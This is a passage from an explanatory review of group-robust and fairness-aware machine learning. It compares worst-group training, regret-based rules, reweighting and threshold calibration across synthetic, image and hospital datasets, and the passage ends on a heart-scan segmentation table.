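One group may have a high loss under any model, as with the bad cameras mentioned earlier. A group's loss under the best possible model is its noise floor. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with squared loss. Group 1's outcome is always 0.1. Group 2's outcome is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the best prediction for it, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. The designer must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone.

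| Prediction | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss | Group 1's regret | Group 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group 2 has the higher loss either way, so worst-group training leads to 0.6. This lowers group 2's loss by only 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21.

The result is similar if the model can predict any number. Worst-group training leads the model to predict 0.5, which is best for group 2, and gives group 1 no weight. Group 2's loss is 0.04 lower than with a prediction of 0.3, and group 1's is 0.12 higher.

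Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the highest regret of any group. A group's regret, or excess risk, is its loss minus its best achievable loss, so this remedy resembles the subtraction that Słowik and Bottou suggest. In the table, it favours 0.3, where the highest regret is 0.03 instead of 0.21. Regret also helps with predictions for new settings. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves that when noise differs between settings, one guarantee about unseen settings holds for regret but may fail for squared error.

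Minimising the highest regret can also give too much protection to a group that would do very well on its own. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has a loss of 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. A second has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and a third has 0.51 and 0.4 (setting the small difference in their example to 0.01). The regret rule selects the second model because its highest regret is 0.5, compared with 0.51 for the third. Compared with the third model, the second lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 but raises group 2's by 0.5. Worst-group training selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

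Regret also compares groups in absolute units, which Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) identify as a problem in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. They predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age is much more informative for non-white workers, so a model could improve on a simple baseline (predicting the mean income) by about ten times as much for them. Minimising the highest regret captures 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but makes predictions for white workers worse than the baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. The two regrets are still about equal. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, predictions fall 1.74 units short of the best possible for white workers and 1.8 units short for non-white workers.

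Han and colleagues prefer to maximise the smallest share of possible improvement that any group receives, which gives both groups 57% of their possible improvement. This rule never leaves a group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is among the available models. The problem is unlikely to be confined to North Dakota. The groups' possible improvements differed by more than a factor of two in 26% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature.

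One paper treats each rule as a way for groups to bargain over a shared model, and shows that different rules follow from different axioms. The paper's own rule doesn't depend on the units used to measure each group's loss, but the paper doesn't claim that this rule is best everywhere. A designer still has to decide which axioms matter.

### When poor data look like a noise floor

Training on regret instead of loss limits how much a hard-to-predict group can worsen results for other groups, but it can also make poor predictions for a group look acceptable. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* proves that if two groups of patients come from the same population, but doctors order extra tests for one of them, the best achievable loss is at least as high for the group with fewer tests. Zero regret for that group means only that the model predicts as well as the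 available tests allow. The patients may still have a high loss that another blood test would reduce.

The designer also has to estimate the best achievable loss for each group. An estimate that is too high understates a group's shortfall, so the group gets too little weight. The researchers therefore subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups. In data from four heart hospitals, this lowered the estimate for the Swiss hospital, which had 123 patients, from 0.238 to 0.076. Training on regret then did worse than group DRO, with a highest regret of 0.276 against 0.197. In simulated data, where the researchers could calculate the best achievable losses, training on regret did better, at 0.39 against 0.51. Regret therefore seems most useful when groups differ in their best achievable loss and each has enough data to estimate it.

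### A fixed number of places

In the cases discussed so far, a designer could in principle improve predictions for one group without affecting another. This isn't possible when a model allocates a fixed number of scholarships or hospital appointments, because a place given to one group is unavailable to the others. Goethals and colleagues consider harms that fall as a group gets more places, such as the share of ill people whom nobody follows up. They prove that minimising the highest group harm then leads to equal harm in every group. If one group were still better off, the designer could reduce the highest harm by moving a place from that group to the worst-off one. Minimax and equal-harm fairness therefore coincide, and equalising harm levels down only if the designer leaves places empty.

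Requiring equal harm can make an allocation much less effective when the designer knows much less about one group. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies allocations such as a city programme for gifted children. Suppose there are 100 places and two equally large groups with the same number of gifted children. School records are better for group 1, so 80% of the children selected from it turn out to be gifted, compared with 20% from group 2. These rates stay the same however many children the programme takes.

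| Rule | Places for groups 1 and 2 | Gifted children found in groups 1 and 2 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find as many as possible | 100 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 80 |
| Maximise the smaller group result | 20 / 80 | 16 / 16 | 32 |
| Maximise the product of the results | 50 / 50 | 40 / 10 | 50 |

Helping the group with the fewest successes gives it most of the places because the programme selects badly within it. If only 1% of the children selected from group 2 were gifted, that group would get about 99 places and the programme would find about two gifted children in total. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this loss has no upper limit.

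The last row shows proportional fairness. They prove that this rule always finds at least half as many people as the best possible allocation when there are two equally large groups and the predictor is well calibrated (its probabilities match the actual frequencies). They also propose a rule that gives each group the same fraction of the successes it would have if it got every place. In the example, this rule also splits the places evenly.

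That second proposal resembles Han and colleagues' relative improvement and has the same weakness as regret. Group 2 gets ten successes instead of 16 because its records are poor, even though it has as many gifted children as group 1. If better tests raised group 2's success rate to 80%, the programme would find 80 gifted children however it divided the places, so total success and equal success would no longer conflict.

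### When collecting data beats reweighting

Ten records with a weight of ten have the same average influence as 100 ordinary records, but the resulting estimate has ten times the variance. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) found that giving more weight to under-represented groups can help, but that the training data's make-up affects performance more consistently. It also proves that combining the two works best. For a given balance between groups, the most precise estimate comes from collecting more records from groups whose losses vary a lot and giving each of those records less weight.

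Collecting extra data from a minority can improve average performance. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and each group's avoidable loss is inversely proportional to its number of records. With 100 records in total, the average loss is lowest when 25 come from the minority. Compared with a proportional sample, which would include only 10, the minority's avoidable loss falls by 60%, the majority's rises by 20% and the population average falls by 20%. Rolf and colleagues found more generally that if data are equally valuable in every group, the best sample for the population as a whole over-represents minorities. They also found that a small first sample can help a designer plan how many records to collect from each group.

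Abernethy and colleagues build data collection into worst-group training. At each step, their algorithm measures every group's loss on a separate comparison set, draws a new record from the worst-served group and updates the model. Their guarantee covers the loss on people outside the data when the records are new, but only the loss on the existing records when the algorithm reuses them. This matters for small groups, whose few records may be unrepresentative. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), Konti, Shen and colleagues try to protect such groups without new data by training against the worst plausible version of each group's data.

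To lower a noise floor, the designer needs new information about each person, such as the result of another medical test, because more records of the same kind can't lower it. Rolf and colleagues add that targeting a group for data collection can expose it to surveillance or bypass its members' consent.

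## Controlled experiments on the choice of groups

In controlled experiments, researchers build a misleading pattern into the training data, so they know what causes the model to serve one group badly and can compare different ways of defining the groups. Giving more weight to the badly served group often fails in these experiments, because the attribute that reveals a disparity may not be the one that causes it.

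### Grouping by the disparity or by its cause

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) based the experiments in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* on a real case. A model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays worked better for one sex than the other, and balancing the training data by sex did not help. Men's and women's X-rays differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

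Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. Each has an outcome to predict, a misleading cue and a second attribute:

| Dataset | Outcome | Misleading cue | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Black or white background | Red or green digit |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA faces | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
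| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

In the training data, the cue matches the outcome in 95% of records for one value of the second attribute and in 80% for the other. In the test data it matches half the time, so it is useless for prediction. If the cue is a pacemaker and the second attribute is sex, a model that relied entirely on the pacemaker would be right for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other on data like the training data. An engineer who saw this 15-point gap might well decide to reweight by sex.

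The researchers trained 306 models with four methods. Group DRO and resampling (drawing equally often from every group) change how much each record counts. The other two methods change the model. One gives each group its own final classifier, and the other is designed to make the model's internal representation of a record the same regardless of its group. They tried 15 ways of dividing the records into groups for the first two methods and 12 for the others.

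Models trained on average loss relied heavily on the cue. On the chest X-rays, their accuracy fell from 89.8% on data like the training data to 65.9% on the test data. Grouping by the second attribute gave even worse overall performance than average-loss training in 10 of 16 experiments, each pairing one dataset with one method. The largest drop was 0.14 in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive record above a random negative one.

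The next table shows accuracy for the value of the second attribute that the models handle worse, averaged over group DRO and resampling. The second column shows how often the cue still matches the outcome when every group has equal weight, as calculated from the design.

| Grouping | Cue matches outcome, by second attribute | Divergence from test data | Worst accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
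| None (average-loss training) | 95% / 80% | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 95% / 80% | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Second attribute | 95% / 80% | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Cue and outcome | 73% / 36% | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, outcome and second attribute | 50% / 50% | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping records by the attribute that showed the disparity worked no better than grouping them at random. The worse-served group's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.4%, which is less than the usual variation between runs, so these averages are better evidence that such grouping fails to help that group than that it harms it. Grouping by the cue and the outcome raised the same group's accuracy by about seven points, even though this method did not use information about who belonged to the group.

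### What weights can and cannot change

Alloula and colleagues attribute these results to how closely reweighting can match the training data to the balanced test data. They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose there are 400 training images of each sex, and the cue matches the outcome in 380 of the men's and 320 of the women's. Reweighting by sex gives all the men's images the same weight, so the cue still matches in 95% of them. Even if women received all the weight, the cue would match in 80% of the weighted data. Grouping by cue and outcome separates the 700 matching images from the 100 others. When these two sets get equal total weight, each non-matching image counts seven times as much as a matching one, and the cue matches in half of the weighted data. It still matches more often for men than for women, but adding sex to the groups removes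 that difference.

Across groupings, the correlation between this divergence and overall performance was between 0.73 and 0.97, depending on the dataset. But most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly confirms that groupings that separate the matching records from the rest perform better than those that don't.

Grouping by the cue alone did not help group DRO or resampling, because most patients with a pacemaker still had the outcome and most without one did not. It did raise the AUC of the method with separate classifiers by 0.07 on the chest X-rays, so the right groups depend partly on the method. Errors in the group labels mattered less. Performance barely changed when up to 10% of the labels were wrong, and worst accuracy, as defined in the table, was 74.1% even when half were wrong.

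A designer can use the best grouping only if they know the cause and have a label for it on each record, and hospitals rarely record which X-rays show a chest drain. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a designer who does not know the cause may do better not to intervene. Random groups lowered worst accuracy by only about one point, though, so a wrong guess did fairly little harm with group DRO or resampling. The experiments cover only spurious correlations, in data that the researchers partly constructed. They did not test label bias, where theory suggests that extra weight can teach a model the recorder's errors.

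### Removing one misleading cue can strengthen another

Real data may contain several misleading cues, and a designer may know about only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a dataset called UrbanCars. The model must classify each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The researchers pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed an urban or country object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images. They vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

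Li and colleagues then gave group DRO labels for one cue or for both. Converting their results into accuracies (in per cent) gives:

| Training | Usual mix of images | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
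| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

With background labels alone, the model relied less on the background and more on the object, and accuracy on cars with an unusual object fell by 17 points. With object labels alone, accuracy on cars with an unusual background fell by 18 points. Accuracy on the worst-served images, where both the background and the object were unusual, rose in both cases, so an engineer who looked only at that number would have seen an improvement. Using both sets of labels raised accuracy on those images far more, but average accuracy fell by six points and accuracy on unusual backgrounds was slightly lower than under average-loss training.

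Inferring the groups did not solve the problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model relies mostly on the background, so Just Train Twice lists mostly images with unusual backgrounds as errors. After a second pass, the model relies more on the object, and the list changes. Retraining with the first list cut the shortfall for unusual backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the shortfall for unusual objects from 11.2 to 13.3. Retraining with the second list raised the background shortfall to 23.3 points and cut the object shortfall to 5.3. If these had been groups of people, the length of the first training run would have determined which group benefited.

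The effect also appears in ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, many training pictures of cardboard cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to test images of cartons raised a standard model's accuracy by 30 points. When Li and colleagues altered the textures in the training images to stop the model from relying on them, the increase grew to 36 points.

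*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model in which every cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer. Suppose the car itself contributes 1 unit of evidence, the background 2 and the object 1.5. If only the object is misleading, the total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the model is right. If training removes the model's reliance on the background, the total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong. The background happened to point to the right answer and had outweighed the object. If both cues are misleading, removing reliance on the background raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5, so the model is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this linear model, removing reliance on a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can make the predictions for another group wrong.

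Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, using edited images, such as birds with swapped backgrounds, instead of group weights. Removing reliance on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% and lowered accuracy on images with only an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Most people would accept that exchange, but the loss can be much larger. On pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

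Both papers offer remedies for cues that the designer can identify. Li and colleagues train several final layers, each on images with one cue altered, and combine their predictions. On UrbanCars this gave at least 90% accuracy in every column of the table above. Alavi's method reached 94.1% on the same dataset's worst group when given a library of suitable edits, but only 72.0% when a generative model had to produce them. Unknown cues remain a problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known cues, and *MiMu* (2025) leaves open what effects interactions between cues have.

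### Random label errors

Methods that give more weight to high-loss records do not require anyone to name a cue, but some of those records may have a high loss only because their labels are wrong.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) changed the labels of a random share of the training images in Waterbirds and CelebA. Just Train Twice and CVaR training put extra weight on the mislabelled images, and their worst-group accuracy fell well below that of the paper's own method. In a synthetic example, Just Train Twice gave most of its extra weight to mislabelled points and kept relying on the misleading feature.

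The proposed method restricts which records can gain weight together. A small second model sets the weights using only the main model's features and the recorded label, and a penalty limits how much information it can use. The second model can pick out waterbirds on land, which share a background, but not scattered images that have nothing in common except being mislabeled. The restriction lowers accuracy very little when the labels are correct. Without added label errors, the method reached 86.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 86.6% for Just Train Twice. CVaR training reached 75.5%, and group DRO, which needs group labels, reached 91.1%.

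However, the errors in this experiment were random. If a recorder wrongly marks many women as negative, the affected records fit a simple description, "women recorded as negative", so the second model could find them and give them extra weight. We therefore shouldn't expect the restriction to protect against label bias.

CVaR training did better in recommender systems, which often give poor suggestions to people with niche tastes. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation*. Group DRO's results depended on which groups the researchers used to calculate the loss, and it handled users who belonged to several groups poorly. CVaR training avoids both problems, and it gave the best results on both of their real-world datasets. The worst-group methods also improved recommendations overall. These results may differ from those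 of the image experiments because a recommender learns from what people chose, so a high loss is more likely to reflect an unusual taste than a wrong label.

### Why more groups mean a lower worst-group score

A designer who doesn't know which groups matter might use as many as possible. This makes worst-group accuracy harder to interpret, because the more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them does badly by chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for every group, and each group has 20 test images. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 70% with four groups and about 55% with 144.

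*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) tested larger numbers of groups, using images redrawn in different artistic styles. It combined two to 12 classes with the same number of styles, which gave four to 144 groups. In training, each class appeared mostly in one style, so the model could use the style as a misleading cue. On several datasets, worst-group accuracy fell close to zero as the number of groups grew, while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Chance explains only part of this fall, because some groups also had very few or unusually poor training images.

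The number of groups affected which method looked best. When there were many groups, discarding records until all groups were the same size often beat group DRO. The researchers attribute this to group DRO's changing weights, which can shift toward small or noisy groups. At 12 classes and 12 styles, none of the methods that train without group labels did significantly better than average-loss training on any of the eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that more varied data may make a model less reliant on any one style. They also found that very low scores make methods hard to tell apart, so the result is weak evidence that average-loss training is safe when there are many groups.

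A noisy worst-group score is also a poor guide for choosing a model's settings. In tests on texture images with at least four classes and four styles, choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher final worst-group accuracy than choosing by the accuracy of the single worst group. With eight classes and eight styles, even overall accuracy was a slightly better guide than worst-group accuracy.

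Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, found that dividing groups more finely made no significant difference. They went only from four training groups to eight, and they measured accuracy on the same few groups each time. Their result suggests that adding a moderate number of groups in training does little harm, but it doesn't show that the lowest accuracy among dozens of small groups is a reliable measure of fairness.

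### Separate thresholds instead of retraining

An engineer can also leave the model as it is and change how its scores become answers. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, did this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It works as follows:

1. For each image in a held-out set, calculate how implausible the model finds the true label.
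2. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores stay below.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is below the threshold.

Coverage is the share of images whose prediction set contains the true label. In one test on Waterbirds, a single threshold gave 89% coverage overall but only 51% for waterbirds on land, which made up 2.5% of the held-out images.

In a Waterbirds test, giving each group its own threshold raised the worst group's coverage to 85% without retraining. Retraining the last layer on balanced data also gave 85% coverage, with a shared threshold. Octadion and colleagues compared several training methods on two datasets, using four pretrained networks. The choice of method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate thresholds. The small effect under separate thresholds is partly built in, because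 a threshold set to cover 90% of a group will cover roughly that share whatever the model, so the more informative finding is how badly a shared threshold can fail.

Coverage is also different from accuracy. In that test, separate thresholds increased the average set for the worst group from 1.08 labels to 1.28. There are only two labels, so a set containing both gives no information about the species. The model gives both labels more often for waterbirds on land, but it is no better at recognising them. This uncertainty may be useful in an audit, but it can disadvantage people when someone has to act on the answer. Octadion and colleagues cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions using such sets, and equalising coverage produced larger disparities in outcomes than any other rule tested.

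Separate thresholds require information about each person's group. When Octadion and colleagues predicted the misleading attribute from the image instead, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of its previous level in 30 of 34 comparisons. They recommend predicting a protected attribute only if the operator already lawfully holds it, or within an internal audit that never affects decisions about individuals. For similar reasons, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) avoid predicting anyone's true group in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. When some people's groups are unknown, they train against the least favourable group assignment consistent with the groups' known or estimated sizes.

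Separate thresholds don't correct biased labels either, since 90% coverage means only that the sets contain the recorded label 90% of the time.

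## Comparisons on hospital records and chest X-rays

In hospital data, the same group may have few records, more complicated illnesses and less accurate labels. Comparing training methods on such data shows whether worst-group training helps on problems that weren't designed to suit it. Two large comparisons from 2022 found that it rarely does, and most later benchmarks have had similar results. These comparisons measure predictions, not what happens to patients. They also usually test a model against labels from the same source as its training labels, so they can miss a bias that both sets share.

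### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used three databases and five prediction tasks:

| Database | Patients | Outcomes to predict |
|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 212,140 | Death in hospital; a stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care, Boston) | 21,139 | Death in hospital |
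| eICU (intensive care across the US) | 30,680 | Death in hospital |

The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, one attribute at a time. The baseline model was trained to minimize average loss across everyone's records. They compared it with training a separate model for each group, sampling equally from every group, choosing a model's settings by its worst-group score, and using five versions of group DRO. They measured loss, AUC and calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted and actual risks.

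With few exceptions, average-loss training did at least as well as every alternative, both overall and for each group. Most of the exceptions were small improvements in calibration. When predicting deaths at Stanford, for example, equal sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. Group DRO's only gain on that task was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. For readmission, no alternative improved on average-loss training. The simpler alternatives typically did better than group DRO.

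### Why younger patients got worse predictions

Group DRO harmed performance most when the groups were age bands. On the Stanford mortality task, it raised loss and calibration error and lowered AUC, particularly for younger patients. The groups' death rates may explain this. The fourth column below is a new calculation of the loss of a model that uses only each group's death rate to make predictions.

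| Age | Patients | Died in hospital | Loss from death rate alone | AUC, average-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| 30–45 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 45–55 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 55–65 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 65–75 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 0.132 | 0.79 |
| 75–90 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 0.170 | 0.73 |

Death is harder to rule out for an 80-year-old than for a 35-year-old, so the oldest group starts with more than four times the loss. Pfohl and colleagues found that groups with higher death rates also had higher actual losses, with few exceptions. Standard group DRO therefore shifts weight towards the oldest patients even if most of their high loss is noise that no model could remove.

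Group DRO harmed younger patients least when it subtracted the loss that comes from the death rate before comparing groups, and most when it set the weights by AUC. The youngest and oldest groups both had an AUC of 0.73. But the youngest group had only about 170 deaths in the whole dataset, so its AUC is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.80), and weights based on it may partly reflect chance.

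These results come mostly from flexible models trained on large datasets. Pfohl and colleagues note that worst-group methods might help more with small datasets or when one group has very few records. They also note that some of their groups were too small to reveal a modest difference, and they don't conclude that average-loss training is enough to make a model fair.

### Chest X-rays and levelling down

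Three of the same researchers also worked on a study of X-rays, so the two studies aren't fully independent. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared average-loss training with nine alternatives on 376,206 images from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and 222,792 from Stanford (CheXpert). The models had to recognise a fracture, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease (labelled "No Finding" in the datasets).

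No method, including Group DRO, did significantly better for the worst-served group than balancing, which repeats records from smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Just Train Twice seemed to do worse. Balancing sometimes beat average-loss training, especially on AUC. The study is therefore evidence against the more elaborate methods, but not against giving small groups more weight.

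Zhang and colleagues also tested three methods that penalise differences in error rates between groups. As they increased the penalty, the differences between ethnic groups shrank to zero, but AUC fell sharply and calibration got worse for every group. Whenever a model correctly identified more of a group's positive cases, it also produced more false positives. This is worse than the usual levelling down, because the worst-served group lost as well.

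### What the label audit found

A program labelled the X-rays in these collections by applying fixed rules to the radiologist's written report. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to reread 1,200 Boston reports that the program had labelled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic category. The label was correct for only 64.1% of them.

The share of correct labels did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The models also performed worst on older patients, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor labels may partly explain the gap.

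The audit covers only one kind of error, because nobody reread reports that the program had marked as abnormal. The radiologist also saw only the text, and so could not catch a disease missing from the original report. The share of correct "No Finding" labels could be low for older patients simply because more of them are ill, even if the program misreads abnormal reports equally often at every age. Suppose it recognises every normal report and wrongly labels a fifth of the abnormal ones "No Finding". If 60 of 100 reports are normal, it gives 68 that label, and about 88% of those are correct. If only 10 are normal, it gives 28 that label, and about 36% are correct.

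Whatever their cause, these labelling errors distort a worst-group score. For example, a test set might contain 100 images labelled "No Finding" from each of two age groups, with 80 of the labels correct in the younger group and 50 in the older. A model that recognised every disease would score 80% and 50% and look badly biased against older people, while a model that repeated all the program's mistakes would score 100% for both groups.

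Worst-group training on these labels could lead a model to copy the program's mistakes if they follow a pattern visible in the X-rays, for example if the program overlooks a phrase for a common condition of old age. If there is no such pattern, the mistakes only add error that training can't remove, and extra weight on older patients achieves little. The test labels come from the same program, so a model that copied its mistakes would get a better worst-group score. Errors in the test labels could also hide a real improvement over balancing, so the finding that nothing beat balancing depends on these labels too.

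As an outside check, Zhang and colleagues compared the predictions with deaths and lengths of stay, much as other researchers had done with a health-cost algorithm. Among patients with the same predicted probability of "No Finding", those in the "Other" ethnic category died more often. Lengths of stay differed by age, but the labels may not be the cause, since hospitals may have other reasons to keep patients of some ages longer.

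### Who counts as worst off

Older patients had the lowest AUC in the Boston X-rays, but *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that performance was worst for patients under 40 in three public collections, and links this to their small share of the data. The paper used the F1 score, which combines the share of ill patients a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. F1 depends on how common the disease is. A model that finds 90% of ill people and clears 90% of healthy ones has an F1 of 0.90 in a group where half are ill, but only 0.64 where a tenth are. Younger patients may therefore rank last partly because they are healthier, and a designer who switched from AUC to F1 could end up prioritizing younger patients instead of older ones.

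A model can also have a good overall score but be of little use on a ward. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for predicting deaths in intensive care. Fixed reweighting had high accuracy, a high AUC and almost no false alarms. But its median detection rate was only about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on the ethnic group, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other methods. Missing these deaths barely lowers accuracy because 89% of patients survived. Whether missing them would harm patients depends on what doctors do when an alarm sounds, which can't be learned from test records.

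Dividing patients into smaller groups can reveal other failures, but the results are less certain. A second model in the same study correctly predicted 80% of deaths among Black patients. It predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare, but two of five among Black women in the "Other" insurance category. One more correct prediction would have raised that last figure from 40% to 60%, so it would be a poor basis for deciding which group needs more weight.

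### Later benchmarks

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) extended the comparison to ten datasets, including skin photographs, eye scans and brain scans. The study trained over 7,000 models using average-loss training and ten other methods. None of the ten was significantly better than average-loss training, either on data from the same source or on data from a different hospital or scanner. However, with 11 methods and about 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, a method's average rank had to be more than three places higher to count as significantly better. The result is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit, but weaker evidence against a small one.

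Zong and colleagues found that a simpler change helped. When they trained models on the average loss but chose the settings by the worst group's AUC, that group did significantly better, without a significant drop in overall AUC. Pfohl and colleagues had found no such improvement in worst-group AUC on the Stanford mortality task, so the benefit may not carry over from images to hospital records.

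A benchmark from this year gives a clearer measurement of levelling down. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned every method separately on seven image datasets. Two of these were medical, and both asked whether a skin condition was malignant. The table gives AUC, overall first and worst group second:

| Training | HAM10000, grouped by age | Fitz17k, grouped by skin type |
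|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.884 / 0.847 | 0.897 / 0.884 |
| Equal sampling | 0.878 / 0.848 | 0.908 / 0.890 |
| Group DRO | 0.877 / 0.840 | 0.907 / 0.901 |
| Random image changes | 0.891 / 0.847 | 0.913 / 0.902 |

Group DRO helped the worse-served skin type but not the worse-served age group. On five of the seven datasets, it made both groups worse off than average-loss training did. The gap between groups narrowed on three of those five, which is levelling down, and widened on the other two, including HAM10000. Overall scores fell by only 1.3 points at most. But these losses occurred even though the researchers had chosen group DRO models because they seemed to avoid this harm on the validation data, where both groups did worse on only two datasets.

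Randomly altering the training images, a standard way to make a model less sensitive to irrelevant details, matched or improved both groups' scores on all seven datasets without using group labels in training. The average-loss baseline was also strong, partly because Tan, Hu and Zhang chose its settings using both groups' scores. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of attending to groups without changing the training objective.

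They also found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but that such gains were harder to get with demographic groups. Delzer and Bender likewise report in their reproducibility study that group DRO noticeably improved average group accuracy on most of their datasets, where the groups corresponded to a known misleading pattern. Age and sex often don't correspond to the pattern that causes the errors, as in the pacemaker test by Alloula and colleagues.

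### Reported successes

Group DRO does better in studies that measure gaps between groups. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) found that group DRO cut the disparity in error rates on the Boston X-rays from 0.254 to 0.163, while AUC fell by only 0.008. On eye scans, the disparity fell from 0.354 to 0.323 and AUC fell by 0.011.

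Their measure divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, for both correct and false alarms. If detection rates of 60% and 80% became 60% and 70%, the ratio would improve from 0.75 to 0.86 although no group had gained. The figures therefore don't show that predictions got better for the worst-served patients, and they are compatible with the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues on the same collection.

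Sun, Li and Sun (2026) report a similar pattern in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, which uses the Stanford X-rays and eight groups that combine age, sex and ethnicity. Group DRO narrowed the gap in error rates from 15.4 to 12.4 points. But overall AUC fell by 1.7 points, and the gap between the best and worst groups' AUC narrowed by only 0.5, so most groups probably got less accurate predictions.

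The largest reported improvement is in stroke diagnosis. *FAST-CAD* (2025) combines group DRO with adversarial training, and the gap between groups fell from 12.8% to 2.3% over 500 passes through the data. This compares the model with itself earlier in training, so it doesn't show how much group DRO adds to ordinary training.

Stronger evidence of a benefit to a neglected group comes from heart scans, although group DRO was not the best method. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, trained models to outline parts of the heart on scans from 4,221 White and only 15 Black people. This is the kind of extreme imbalance that Pfohl and colleagues had not tested. Experts drew the correct outlines without seeing demographic information, so label bias is less of a concern than with the X-ray reports. The scores measure how far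 the model's outline overlaps with the expert's, from 0 to 1:

| Training | White people, median | Black people, median |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Fixed reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Equal sampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |

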